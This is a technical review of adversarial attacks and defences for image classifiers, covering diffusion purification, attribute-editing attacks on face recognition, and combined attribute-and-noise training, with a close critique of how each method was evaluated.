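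Adversarial purification tries to remove the attack from an image before classification, without changing the classifier. Most recent versions use a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. These versions are suited to pixel noise but have trouble with changes such as blur and distortion, which can shift many pixel values by large amounts.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, extend purification to any change with a known formula $T(z;a)$. Given an attacked image $x'$, their method searches for both the clean image $z$ and the size $a$ of the change that produced it:

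$$\min_{z,\,a}\ \|D(z+n)-z\|^2+\lambda_1\,\phi(a)+\lambda_2\,\|x'-T(z;a)\|^2$$

The first term measures how well the diffusion model $D$ recovers $z$ after random noise $n$ is added. $D$ does this well when $z$ looks like a natural photograph, so the term favours natural images. The second term penalises large changes. The third requires the clean image, once changed, to roughly match what the classifier received. The method alternates between improving $z$ and improving $a$, usually for 500 rounds, and passes the final $z$ to the classifier.

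Users must specify in advance which kinds of change the purifier should handle. For combined attacks, Nan and colleagues use a joint version that chains four kinds: blur, a patch covering part of the image, small displacements of pixels, and noise. Each has an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 that blends the changed image with the unchanged one, so the purifier can switch off a change that the attacker did not use. They did not test colour changes, although the method could include them.

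On 512 photographs of traffic signs, an attack with all four changes left the undefended classifier with 12.7% accuracy. DiffPure, a standard purification method for noise, raised this to 30.0%, and chaining the four changes without adjustable blending weights raised it to 37.1%. The joint version, which includes those weights, raised it to 54.5%, 17 points more than the chain without them.

These figures do not show how much worse a combination is than its parts, because Nan and colleagues reduced the size of each change when combining them to keep the signs recognisable. Displacement alone at full size left the undefended classifier with 1.6% accuracy and the joint version with 37.4%, both lower than under the combined attack. A fair comparison would need single attacks at the reduced sizes.

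It is also doubtful whether the attacker took the purifier into account. Nan and colleagues call their attacks white-box, which normally means that the attacker knows the whole defence. But their stated objective maximises the classifier's loss on the altered image and does not include the purifier. An attacker who ignores the purifier will often choose changes that it can remove, even if other changes would survive purification.

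Their result for DiffPure strengthens this doubt. They measured 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under noise of 8/255, using a newer diffusion model than the original. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-evaluations of diffusion purification that used stronger attacks and found robust accuracy of 46.8% and 45.8%. The newer model may account for some of this gap of more than 30 points, but probably not all of it.

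An adapted attack has to compute gradients through every round of cleaning, which takes a lot of memory, and average over the random noise that the purifier adds. *ADBM* (2024) describes how to do this for DiffPure by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) goes further with an attack whose memory use does not grow with the number of rounds. The calculation would be even heavier for NAPPure, because each round already uses a gradient that the attacker would have to differentiate again. Without such a test, the 54.5% is best read as accuracy against an attacker who does not know the images are being cleaned.

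## Attacks that change attributes alone with image generators

An attacker who changes a smile or a hair colour has to search an attribute editor's settings for one that makes the classifier fail.

### How an editor separates a smile from a face

In the editors that these studies use, an encoder $E$ extracts the features of a photograph $x$, and a decoder $D$ redraws the photograph from those features and a short list $a$ of attribute values, such as 1 for glasses and 0 for no smile:

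$$G(x,a)=D(E(x),a)$$

During training, the decoder has to reproduce the photograph from its features and its true attribute values. If the features also recorded the glasses, the decoder could ignore $a$. A Fader Network, one common design, prevents this by training another network to predict the attributes from the features alone, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. Once the features contain no information about the glasses, the decoder needs $a$ to determine whether to draw them.

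AttGAN, a later design, drops the requirement that the features contain no information about the attributes. It uses a classifier to check that each edited face has the requested attributes, and it must still reproduce the original face accurately when the attributes stay the same.

### Following the gradient to a slider setting

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, connect an editor to the classifier under attack and treat the two as one network. The attacker lowers the margin, the score of the correct label $y$ minus the highest score of any other label:

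$$m(a)=f_y(G(x,a))-\max_{t\ne y}f_t(G(x,a))$$

The attack has succeeded once the margin is negative. (The published formula subtracts the scores the other way round, which would end the attack before it started.) The chain rule gives the effect of each attribute value on the margin:

$$\nabla_a m=\Big(\frac{\partial G}{\partial a}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_{\tilde x}\,m,\qquad \tilde x=G(x,a)$$

The factor on the right has one entry for each of the 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 colour image, and shows how the margin changes with that value. The other factor shows how each pixel value changes with each attribute. Their product is the gradient, which has one number per attribute. If it is −0.4 for the smile and +0.1 for the glasses, the attacker widens the smile and makes the glasses fainter to lower the margin, then redraws the face and computes the gradient again.

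The budget is a range of attribute values. For Fader Networks, the range is −3 to 3, where 0 means the attribute is absent and 1 means it is present, so the attacker can exaggerate an attribute far beyond what an ordinary face has. For AttGAN, the range is −1 to 1.

### What the number of attributes does to accuracy

Joshi and colleagues attacked a small gender classifier they had trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. They report its clean accuracy as 99.7% in the main text and 95.6% in the appendix. The next table shows its accuracy on 500 test faces when the attacker uses their gradient search and when the attacker keeps the most harmful of ten random settings.

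| Editor | Attributes | Gradient search | Ten random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, one attribute | glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| | age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| | nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader, three attributes | glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| | glasses, age, smile | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Three Fader editors in a row | glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
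| | age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| | the same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

When a single Fader Network changes three attributes instead of one, accuracy drops from 14–52% to 1–3%. Accuracy also drops for an age classifier, from 48–70% with one attribute to 7–28% with three.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Accuracy was 18% after running three one-attribute editors in a row, higher than the 14% after the nose editor alone, even though the chain includes that editor. Each editor also blurs the face a little, and the blurring accumulates.

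Joshi and colleagues report that adding eyebrows as a sixth attribute in the AttGAN attack lowered accuracy by about 30 points. But ten random tries with only five attributes lowered it to 32.8%, so the gradient search must have missed many successful attacks. An attacker with six attributes can leave the eyebrows unchanged, so true robust accuracy with six cannot be above 32.8% either, although measured accuracy was near 40% with both searches. Most of the apparent effect of the eyebrows therefore comes from the gradient search performing poorly with five attributes. The experiment also had no control measuring the classifier's accuracy on faces that AttGAN redrew without changing any attribute.

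The general claim that more attributes help the attacker is still sound. In the linear model described earlier, an attribute that moves the image along a fixed direction $v$ takes at most $r|w^\top v|$ off the margin. With $k$ such attributes the attacker can remove

$$r\sum_{j=1}^{k}|w^\top v_j|$$

and this sum never falls when $k$ grows. Joshi and colleagues prove an upper bound on a linear classifier's error that also rises with $k$, although a rising upper bound only permits more errors and does not guarantee them. They also tested a small network on synthetic data built from shrunken MNIST digits, with an attacker who could change the image along only $k$ directions. Accuracy fell as $k$ grew. For the same $k$, passing the altered image through a non-linear function made the attack weaker, which they found surprising.

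They also compared their attack with pixel noise, setting the noise budget to the largest change that the three-attribute attacks made to any pixel value, which was 87% of the full range. At this budget PGD reduced accuracy to 26.2%, while the best attribute attack reduced it to 1%, so they conclude that theirs is stronger. The gap has more to do with their PGD than with the strength of the attribute attack. A budget this large lets an attack turn any image uniform grey, so PGD's failure to bring accuracy close to zero is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. The Carlini-Wagner attack, another gradient attack on pixels, brought accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

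### A separate slider for every feature

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns each face into a list of numbers called an embedding, and accepts a pair if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. The attacker tries to alter one person's photograph so that the network accepts it as a particular other person.

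One attack uses StarGAN, an attribute editor, to change 17 attributes of a face, such as smiling, blond hair and pale skin. For each attribute, it makes an edited version of the face, then searches for an image between the original and the edit that fools the network. The obvious way to search is to vary a single number that moves the attribute from its old value to its new one. This fooled the main network tested on only one of 1,280 pairs (0.08%), and three other networks on at most 0.31%.

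The other way is to mix the two images inside the editor. Let $F_{\text{orig}}$ and $F_{\text{edit}}$ be the features halfway through the editor for the original and the edited face. The attack computes

$$F^{*}=M\odot F_{\text{orig}}+(1-M)\odot F_{\text{edit}},\qquad x^{*}=D(F^{*})$$

where $M$ holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Mixing fooled the same network on 100% of pairs when the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000, and on 99.5% when it allowed one in 10,000.

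This method gives the attacker far more freedom than a single slider. According to the supplement by Qiu and colleagues, the features form 512 grids of 28 by 28, so $M$ has 401,408 weights. The photograph, at 112 pixels wide, has only 37,632 pixel values. For example, suppose that switching four features from their original to their edited values would change the attacker's score by +3, −2, +4 and −4. A single slider has to switch all four together, for a gain of 1. Separate weights let the attacker switch only the first and third, for a gain of 7. Pixel noise had the same advantage over a brightness shift in the linear model.

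A penalty for differences between neighbouring weights keeps the mixture fairly smooth, but the attack sets no limit on how far a pixel may change. The edit itself contributes little to the attack's success. Without mixing, the fully edited faces fooled each network on at most 0.31% of pairs, even when the attacker could pick the best of the 17 attributes. Qiu and colleagues credit the success to "adding adversarial perturbations through interpolation". The result is closer to noise in the shape of an edit than to a change of attribute, so the attack's success rate is weak evidence that smiles or blond hair alone can fool networks.

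Gao and colleagues write that attribute attacks without pixel noise do limited damage, especially when few attributes are available. This holds for the single-slider attack of Qiu and colleagues, but not for the three-attribute Fader attacks of Joshi and colleagues. Differences in set-up probably explain most of the gap. The Fader attacks only had to flip a two-way classification, which is much easier than making a face match one chosen stranger, as the slider attack had to do. They could also go well beyond the ordinary edited face, where the slider stops.

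At the stricter threshold, edits to the whole face or its colour, such as pale skin, worked more often than edits to a small area. Arching the eyebrows or slightly opening the mouth succeeded on fewer than half of the pairs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the networks handle local shape better than colour. A simpler possibility is that mixing can change the picture only where the original and edited features differ, and making the skin pale changes a larger area than arching the eyebrows does.

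They also sent the altered photographs to commercial verification services without access to the services' networks. The next table gives the share of them that each service accepted as the target person, at thresholds that allow one false match in 1,000. The noise comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Photograph | Face++ | AliYun |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Edited | 4.2% | 0.5% |
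| Original with noise | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Edited, then noise | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Mixed features | 67.7% | 36.5% |

Editing a face before adding noise raised the success rate on Face++ by ten points, although editing alone raised it by only two. On AliYun, the gain was two points. None of these attacks had a fixed noise budget, so part of the difference may come from the amount of noise rather than from combining noise with editing.

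### Noise training on ten people

Qiu and colleagues tested whether adversarial training against pixel noise would help. They trained a network to recognise ten people from CelebA, using seven-step PGD with a noise budget of 8/255 as the training attack.

| Training | No attack | PGD noise | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise | 86.7% | 46.7% | 10.0% |

Noise training gave much less protection against the mixed features than against noise. But every figure in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of about 30 photographs. If so, 10% means three correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%, and 46.7% means 14.

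The attacks also had different budgets, since PGD could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and the feature attack had no such limit. A network that resists small changes may well fail under larger ones of any kind, so this result does not show that attribute changes need a different defence. Repeating the test with the feature attack capped at 8/255 would show whether the size or the kind of change caused the failure.

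A detector that looks for inconsistent facial attributes did no better. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered photographs, it flagged only 8% of the altered ones.

### Training on new combinations of attributes

Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, replace the noise in the usual min-max formula with a change of attributes. If $\alpha_i$ lists the attributes of training image $i$, the aim is

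$$\min_\theta\sum_{i}\ \max_{|\hat\alpha_i-\alpha_i|\le\epsilon}L\big(\theta,x_{\hat\alpha_i},y_i\big)$$

where $x_{\hat\alpha_i}$ is the same image with attributes $\hat\alpha_i$. Nobody can photograph every such image, so a stand-in produces it. For objects the stand-in is AttGAN, for rotation and translation it is the exact formula, and for bad weather and camera faults it is a mixture of blur and random noise.

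The search that they actually run is not the maximum in this formula. Each step changes the attributes by

$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\mu\nabla_\alpha\big(\ell_{\text{class}}-\gamma\,\ell_{\text{far}}\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the step size, $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss and $\ell_{\text{far}}$ measures how far the new image's attributes and internal features are from those of the original. PGD steps up the classification loss, whereas this update steps down it and up the distance. It looks for images that are unlike the original but that the classifier still labels correctly, and it never clips the attributes back into the budget $\epsilon$. That makes the method a way of generating varied training images, with no guarantee that they include the worst ones.

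Gokhale and colleagues tested it on three tasks. For the first, they built CLEVR-Singles, a set of 70,000 computer-drawn images, each showing one block. The classifier has to name the block's colour, while its shape, size, material and position may vary. In one test, the training images cover only some combinations of size and position. In the other, the classifier trains on rubber and metal blocks in the two northern quarters of the scene and is tested on both materials in the southern quarters, so only the position is new.

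The second task uses MNIST images randomly rotated by up to 45 degrees, shifted by up to ten pixels and rescaled. The third uses CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and low contrast. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with the best method that changes only pixel values.

| Test | Ordinary | Best pixel method | Attribute-guided |
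|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, new sizes and positions | 89.9% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Blocks, new positions | 59.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| MNIST, rotation | 84.4% | 87.4% | 84.9% |
| MNIST, translation | 27.7% | 29.3% | 53.0% |
| MNIST, scale | 95.8% | 98.3% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, all three | 21.9% | 23.1% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.4% | 70.0% | 72.3% |

The large gains are in translation and in the mixture that includes it, while the pixel methods did slightly better on rotation and scale. Much of the gain probably comes from having more varied images, because a rival method that added rotated, shifted and rescaled digits from another generative model reached 39.4% on the mixture, only two points less. Increasing the number of added images from 30% to 70% of the training set mattered more, raising accuracy on the mixture to about 50%.

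All these tests use random or fixed changes, so they measure average accuracy, which cannot be compared with robust accuracy under a grid search. Engstrom and colleagues showed how much the two can differ.

Gokhale and colleagues also write that their method beats pixel-level training even on imperceptible noise. However, they report no attack with bounded noise, and an existing noise defence was more accurate than theirs on the random noise in CIFAR-10-C (75.4% compared with 65.8%). That defence scored only 26.4% on low-contrast images and 35.2% on foggy ones, compared with 71.2% and 73.1% for the ordinary network. Hsiung and colleagues later found the same weakness to contrast changes in noise-trained networks.

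### Does the edited face keep its label?

All of these figures rest on the premise that people would still give the edited image its original label.

Joshi and colleagues report no human check, although they mention an earlier study that paid online workers to confirm the class of generated faces. A check would have been cheap, because asking people the gender of just 500 edited faces would estimate the share whose label had changed to within about four percentage points.

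Qiu and colleagues ran a user study of image quality. Their 77 participants saw an original and an altered photograph for two seconds and then chose the more reasonable-looking one. They chose the mixed-feature image in 39% of trials and the Carlini-Wagner image in 30%, where 50% would mean that they could not tell which was better. The study did not test whether the altered face still belonged to the same person, which is the label in face verification. The 17 attributes include youth, chubbiness and a receding hairline, and changing any of these could make a person harder to recognise.

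When Gokhale and colleagues raised the weight $\gamma$, which rewards distance from the original, AttGAN began to generate images with several blocks of different colours. The task was to name the colour of a single block, so these images no longer had a correct label, which is visible without a study. None of AttGAN's training images had more than one block.

Editors also change attributes they were not asked to change, and the way a Fader Network learns makes this likely. Its encoder is trained to produce features from which a second network cannot guess the attribute being edited, such as a moustache. In photographs of celebrities, moustaches and gender are correlated, so the second network could use cues to gender to guess the moustache. The encoder therefore has to remove those cues too, and the decoder must fill them in from the moustache setting. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that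 facial attributes cannot be separated perfectly, and say that this makes editors with several attributes hard to train.

This raises doubts about their most striking single-attribute result, the fall to 14% accuracy when only the nose slider is moved. If CelebA's annotators marked that nose shape more often for one gender, the slider may change much more than the nose. When a gender classifier's prediction changes on such a face, the new prediction may match what a person would see.

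The same ambiguity affects attribute attacks used to diagnose bias. In *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) attack a classifier through AttGAN and record how far each attribute moves on average over 10,000 faces. Their attack also changes the pixels that enter the editor, because changing attributes alone gave unstable results. For a classifier of perceived gender, the lipstick and beard attributes moved most. People use those cues too, so the finding could mean that the classifier relies on stereotypes or that the edits changed the gender a person would perceive.

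Their measure can also give a high score to an attribute that hardly affects the classifier's output. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every attribute moves by the same amount whether its effect is large or tiny. An attribute therefore scores highly if its gradient keeps pointing the same way.

The larger the set of allowed edits, the more likely it is that one of them changes the label people would give an image. Let $V(A)$ be the share of test images for which people would give the original label to every image in the allowed set $A$. A classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of $V(A)$, not 100%, because each image whose label changes somewhere in $A$ would count as an error. Adding attributes or widening their range can lower $V(A)$ but never raise it. If each of six sliders changed the label of 5% of faces, independently of the others, $V(A)$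 would be about 74%. More attributes therefore lower measured accuracy in two ways, by giving the attacker more ways to fool the classifier and by producing more images whose original label is no longer correct. Without human labels, the fall from 14% to 1% in the experiments of Joshi and colleagues could have either cause.

Attribute-guided training teaches the classifier a wrong answer if an edit changes an image's correct label but the old label is kept.

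Later attacks on face recognition choose their edits more carefully. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) predicts which attributes matter most for each face and changes those, instead of applying the same edit to everyone. Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, change attributes to fool networks that the attacker cannot inspect. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, search only for changes meant to preserve identity, so that the original label should still apply. They use StyleGAN, a generator that draws a face from a list of numbers, and let the attacker change these numbers only along directions tied to chosen attributes. Each direction has its own limit, which can be tighter for attributes that soon make a person unrecognisable.

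## The experiment that optimises attributes and pixel noise together

Gao and colleagues search for attribute changes and pixel noise at the same time, whereas Joshi and colleagues changed attributes without adding noise, and Rowe and colleagues fixed the rotation before adding any. Gao and colleagues' semantic-preserving adversarial (SPA) attack changes an attribute, adds noise, measures the classifier's loss on the result, and uses that loss to adjust both. The attacker can therefore abandon a rotation that works well alone for one that works better with noise. Gao and colleagues also train classifiers on the attacked images and compare them with classifiers trained in other ways.

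### Attributes that a gradient can adjust

The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the attribute, so a small change in an attribute, such as an angle or a smile, has to produce a small change in the image. For rotation and scaling, the attack uses a spatial transformer network, which applies the exact formula for the transformation and interpolates pixel values. Before the attack, another network estimates the image's current angle or size, and the spatial transformer uses this estimate to bring the image to a standard position, so any error in the estimate carries over to the final rotation.

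Smiles have no such formula, so the attack uses the editor that Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection*, developed. An encoder turns the face into a list of numbers $c$, and a matrix $M$ with one row per attribute reads the attribute values from it. Besides learning to reproduce the face, the editor is trained to minimise

$$\|Mc-a\|^2+\|c-M^\top a\|^2$$

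where $a$ lists the annotated attributes. The first term makes the values that $M$ reads match the annotations. The second keeps the rest of $c$ small, which discourages the encoder from storing a second copy of the smile there. To give the face new attributes $a'$, the editor computes

$$c'=c-M^\top(Mc-a')$$

and a decoder draws the new face from $c'$.

Suppose $c$ is $(1,\,0.5)$ and the smile's row of $M$ is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The smile value is then $0.6+0.4=1$. To set it to 0, the editor subtracts the row once, which gives $(0.4,\,-0.3)$. The component of $c$ at right angles to the row, along $(-0.8,\,0.6)$, stays at −0.5. The edit therefore doesn't change the part of the code that has no effect on $M$'s output, although the decoder may still render that part differently.

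In tests on CelebA, changing the smile with the editor of Li and colleagues altered a separate classifier's score for an open mouth by 0.01, compared with 0.20 for a Fader Network and 0.07 for AttGAN. All three editors had to learn 40 attributes at once, far more than the Fader Network and AttGAN usually handle. The images from Li and colleagues' editor were less realistic. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where 0 is best, it scored 35.0, compared with 26.3 for the Fader Network and 7.3 for AttGAN. Fifty participants also judged edits of smiles and open mouths, and 26.8% of their ratings were "unrecognisable or unchanged". The tests did not measure whether changing a smile alters a person's apparent gender, the label in Gao and colleagues' face experiment.

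### A network that produces the noise

PGD computes noise directly from the gradient. The SPA attack instead trains a network to produce it, using a method from Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*. The generator $g$ receives the image, its correct label $y$, the noise so far $\delta^t$, the gradient of the loss, and a short list of numbers $z$ called the diversity variable. It builds up the noise in steps:

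$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}\,g(x,z;\,y,\delta^{t},\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

As in PGD, $\Pi$ clips the noise back into the budget. The published pseudocode adds each step to the noise-free image, which looks like a misprint because it would probably limit the noise to a quarter of its budget. In the accompanying code, *l2l da* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), the generator takes ten steps and $z$ has eight entries.

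Different values of $z$ should give different noise for the same image, so that the attacker has alternatives to try. To encourage this, training rewards the generator for a high value of

$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{\tfrac1T\sum_{t}\|x^{t}(z_1)-x^{t}(z_2)\|_1}{\|z_1-z_2\|_1}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two random draws. If the entries of the two draws differ by 2 in total and the resulting images differ by 30 in total, the value is 15. A generator that ignores $z$ gets 0. The generator is trained to raise a weighted sum of this value and the classifier's loss.

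### One loss for both searches

Write $h(x,\alpha)$ for the image after its attribute has been set to $\alpha$. The whole problem is then

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A},\,z\in\mathcal{Z}}L(\theta,x_{\text{spa}},y)\Big],\qquad x_{\text{spa}}=\Pi\big(h(x,\alpha)+\epsilon\,g(h(x,\alpha),z)\big)$$

This attack can use both budgets in full, so it is a composition adversary. But it cannot reach every image in the composition set, because it can only add noise that the generator can produce.

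To attack an image, the method repeats four steps:

1. Set the attribute of the original image to the current $\alpha$.
2. Run the noise generator on the result with the current $z$.
3. Pass the loss back through the classifier, the generator and the attribute change to get its gradients with respect to $\alpha$ and $z$.
4. Move $\alpha$ and $z$ in the directions that raise the loss.

After ten rounds, it builds the final image from the last $\alpha$ and $z$. If the generator takes ten steps each time, as in Jang and colleagues' code, each image requires 110 noise steps.

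Unlike the two-stage attack of Rowe and colleagues, the SPA attack can adjust the rotation to suit the noise. But it uses gradients to search for the angle, a method Engstrom and colleagues found far weaker than grid search. The published loop also has no step that keeps $\alpha$ within its allowed range, so it is unclear how the attack enforces a limit such as 45 degrees.

### Training the classifier and the generator against each other

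SPA training uses three versions of each training image: the original, one with a random attribute value and generated noise, and one produced by the full SPA attack. Training updates the classifier's parameters to lower the sum of the three losses, and the noise generator's parameters to raise the loss on the attacked versions and keep the noise diverse. The attribute editor is trained beforehand and stays fixed.

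This mix of easier and harder images may help for the same reason as Rowe and colleagues' alternating training, although SPA training includes no images with only noise or only an attribute change.

### Rotation and noise on pictures of clothes

Gao and colleagues used four datasets, each with one attribute in the main comparison:

- MNIST digits, scaled to between 0.7 and 1.3 times their size.
- FashionMNIST, which has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing, rotated by up to 45 degrees.
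- CelebA faces, reduced to 32 pixels wide, with the smile as the attribute and gender as the label.
- SICAPv2, a set of prostate tissue images that the classifier sorts into cancerous and non-cancerous, rotated by up to 45 degrees.

The noise budget was 0.1 for the first two and 0.01 for the others, about a third of the usual sizes. The classifier was always ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network. Once a classifier was ready for testing, the noise generator was trained for another 100,000 updates so that it could adapt to the defence.

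An ablation on FashionMNIST shows what each part of the attack contributes. The columns correspond to four ways of training the classifier: ordinary training, the attribute-guided method of Gokhale and colleagues, adversarial training on Carlini-Wagner noise, and SPA training.

| Attack | Ordinary | Attribute-guided | Carlini-Wagner | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
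| Rotation alone | 74.5% | 85.4% | 75.4% | 88.5% |
| Generated noise alone | 7.4% | 13.0% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Both | 0.9% | 1.9% | 50.9% | 80.0% |

Noise alone removes nearly all of the ordinary network's accuracy, so adding rotation can lower it only slightly further. The SPA-trained network is more informative. Rotation lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points and noise by 8.2, so a union adversary, which applies one change or the other to each image but not both, would leave between 80.3% and 84.3% of images correctly classified. The joint attack, which applies both changes to the same image, left 80.0%, between 0.3 and 4.3 points lower.

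For the network trained on Carlini-Wagner noise, rotation alone lowered accuracy by 17 points, but adding rotation to noise lowered it by only one more point. This could happen if almost every image misclassified under rotation was also misclassified under noise. But the joint attack also missed many errors on this network, because PGD noise alone reduced accuracy to 36.4%, 14.5 points lower than the joint attack did.

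Another ablation replaces the optimised values of $\alpha$ and $z$ with random ones. With both random, the ordinary network was still only 5.4% accurate, and optimising both lowered this to 0.9%. The SPA-trained network was 83.3% accurate with both random, 82.1% with only the rotation optimised, 82.6% with only $z$ optimised, and 80.0% with both optimised. Joint optimisation, the main new idea, therefore reduced the strongest defence's accuracy by about three points compared with random values.

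### Smiling faces and prostate tissue

The next table gives accuracy on CelebA. The smile attack comes from Joshi and colleagues. "Generated" means noise from the generator alone, and the next column adds a random change of smile. The row label "PGD and random smile" means training on faces with a random smile setting and PGD noise.

| Training | No attack | Smile | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | Generated | Generated, random smile | SPA |
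|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 88.3% | 13.8% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| Attribute-guided | 94.0% | 94.2% | 37.4% | 35.8% | 41.8% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.2% | 91.5% | 58.0% | 49.7% | 54.2% | 52.2% | 50.8% |
| PGD | 94.8% | 90.7% | 64.3% | 90.5% | 55.4% | 53.3% | 50.4% |
| Generated | 95.2% | 90.9% | 67.4% | 69.4% | 72.4% | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| PGD and random smile | 94.0% | 92.7% | 64.6% | 88.1% | 56.2% | 55.3% | 55.4% |
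| SPA | 94.3% | 94.1% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 91.9% | 89.8% | 89.1% |

The corresponding table for prostate tissue has rotation in place of the smile.

| Training | No attack | Rotation | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | Generated | Generated, random rotation | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 80.7% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Attribute-guided | 76.2% | 87.9% | 4.3% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
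| Carlini-Wagner | 87.3% | 78.3% | 30.4% | 28.3% | 26.3% | 23.7% | 22.1% |
| PGD | 88.9% | 78.9% | 67.3% | 33.5% | 41.4% | 30.3% | 37.3% |
| Generated | 88.8% | 80.2% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| PGD and random rotation | 89.4% | 87.4% | 65.3% | 55.1% | 46.3% | 45.3% | 40.7% |
| SPA | 89.2% | 88.4% | 62.1% | 85.3% | 76.9% | 70.5% | 63.0% |

SPA training gives the best accuracy under the SPA attack on both datasets and lowers clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points. It also gives the best accuracy on all four datasets under the most damaging attack that Gao and colleagues ran on each network, leading by 7 to 27 points.

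Some of this lead comes from testing with the same attack as in training. On the tissue images, the SPA-trained network kept 76.9% accuracy under noise from the generator, the kind it had trained on, but 62.1% under Carlini-Wagner noise, where the PGD-trained network kept 67.3%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that a defence can overfit to the attack used in training, even when that attack is the strongest one known.

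The fairest comparison for SPA training is with the network trained on PGD noise and random attribute changes together, because it was also trained on combined changes. Under the SPA attack, that network scored 55.4% on faces and 40.7% on tissue, compared with 89.1% and 63.0% for SPA training. But on faces, both this network and the PGD-trained one show a sign of faulty training.

### How much comes from a better noise search

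On CelebA, the PGD-trained network kept 90.5% accuracy under PGD noise but only 55.4% under generated noise with the same budget. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 35% of the faces. A gap this large suggests that the network learned to mask its gradients, that PGD was badly tuned, or both. Gao and colleagues do not report the number of PGD steps, so the cause is unclear.

The joint attack lowered this network's accuracy to 50.4%, 40 points below the PGD figure. Replacing PGD with the generator accounts for 35 of those points, and the smile and the joint optimisation account for the other five, so comparing only the two accuracy figures would greatly overstate the effect of adding a smile to noise. Changing the smile alone lowered this network's accuracy by about four points.

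On tissue images the order was reversed. PGD lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 33.5%, while Carlini-Wagner noise left it at 67.3%. Since no noise attack was consistently the strongest, the fairest way to measure what an attribute adds is to compare accuracy under the joint attack with accuracy under the strongest noise-only attack on the same network.

By that measure, the smile lowered the SPA-trained network's accuracy on CelebA by a further 0.6 points, from 89.7% under PGD noise alone to 89.1% under the joint attack. Nearly all of this network's accuracies are multiples of 0.05%, which suggests a test set of 2,000 faces and a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the drop is too small to interpret. The accuracies of the networks trained on PGD and Carlini-Wagner noise do not follow this pattern, so it may be that they were tested on a different set of faces.

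The clearest sign of a real combined effect comes from the attribute-guided network on MNIST. Its accuracy was 95.8% under rescaling alone and 12.4% under the best noise-only attack, so a union of those two attacks would leave at least 11.5%. The joint attack left 2.2%, at least nine points lower. The generator alone was slightly weaker than PGD (14.0%), so a stronger noise generator is unlikely to explain the difference. However, this network has almost no defence against noise, and none of the networks trained to resist noise shows a comparable effect.

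### Attacks that the joint search misses

A complete joint search would never do worse than a noise-only attack, because it could leave the attribute unchanged. But in 9 of the 28 cases in the main comparison, which covers seven kinds of training on four datasets, a noise-only attack reduced accuracy further than the SPA attack did. For example, the FashionMNIST network trained on Carlini-Wagner noise had 36.4% accuracy under PGD and 50.9% under the SPA attack. On MNIST the gap was larger, with 41.3% under PGD and 64.2% under the SPA attack.

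The final column of the published table is meant to give the lowest accuracy in each row, but five of its 28 entries don't. In four of the five, the true lowest value is the accuracy under PGD. For the MNIST network just mentioned, the column gives 62.8% instead of 41.3%. Correcting these entries doesn't change which defence comes first, but it lowers the worst-case accuracy of some of its rivals.

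Even a correct minimum would overstate robustness, because different attacks may cause errors on different images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The SPA-trained network classified 62.1% of tissue images correctly under Carlini-Wagner noise and 63.0% under the SPA attack. The share it classified correctly under both is between 36% and 62%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

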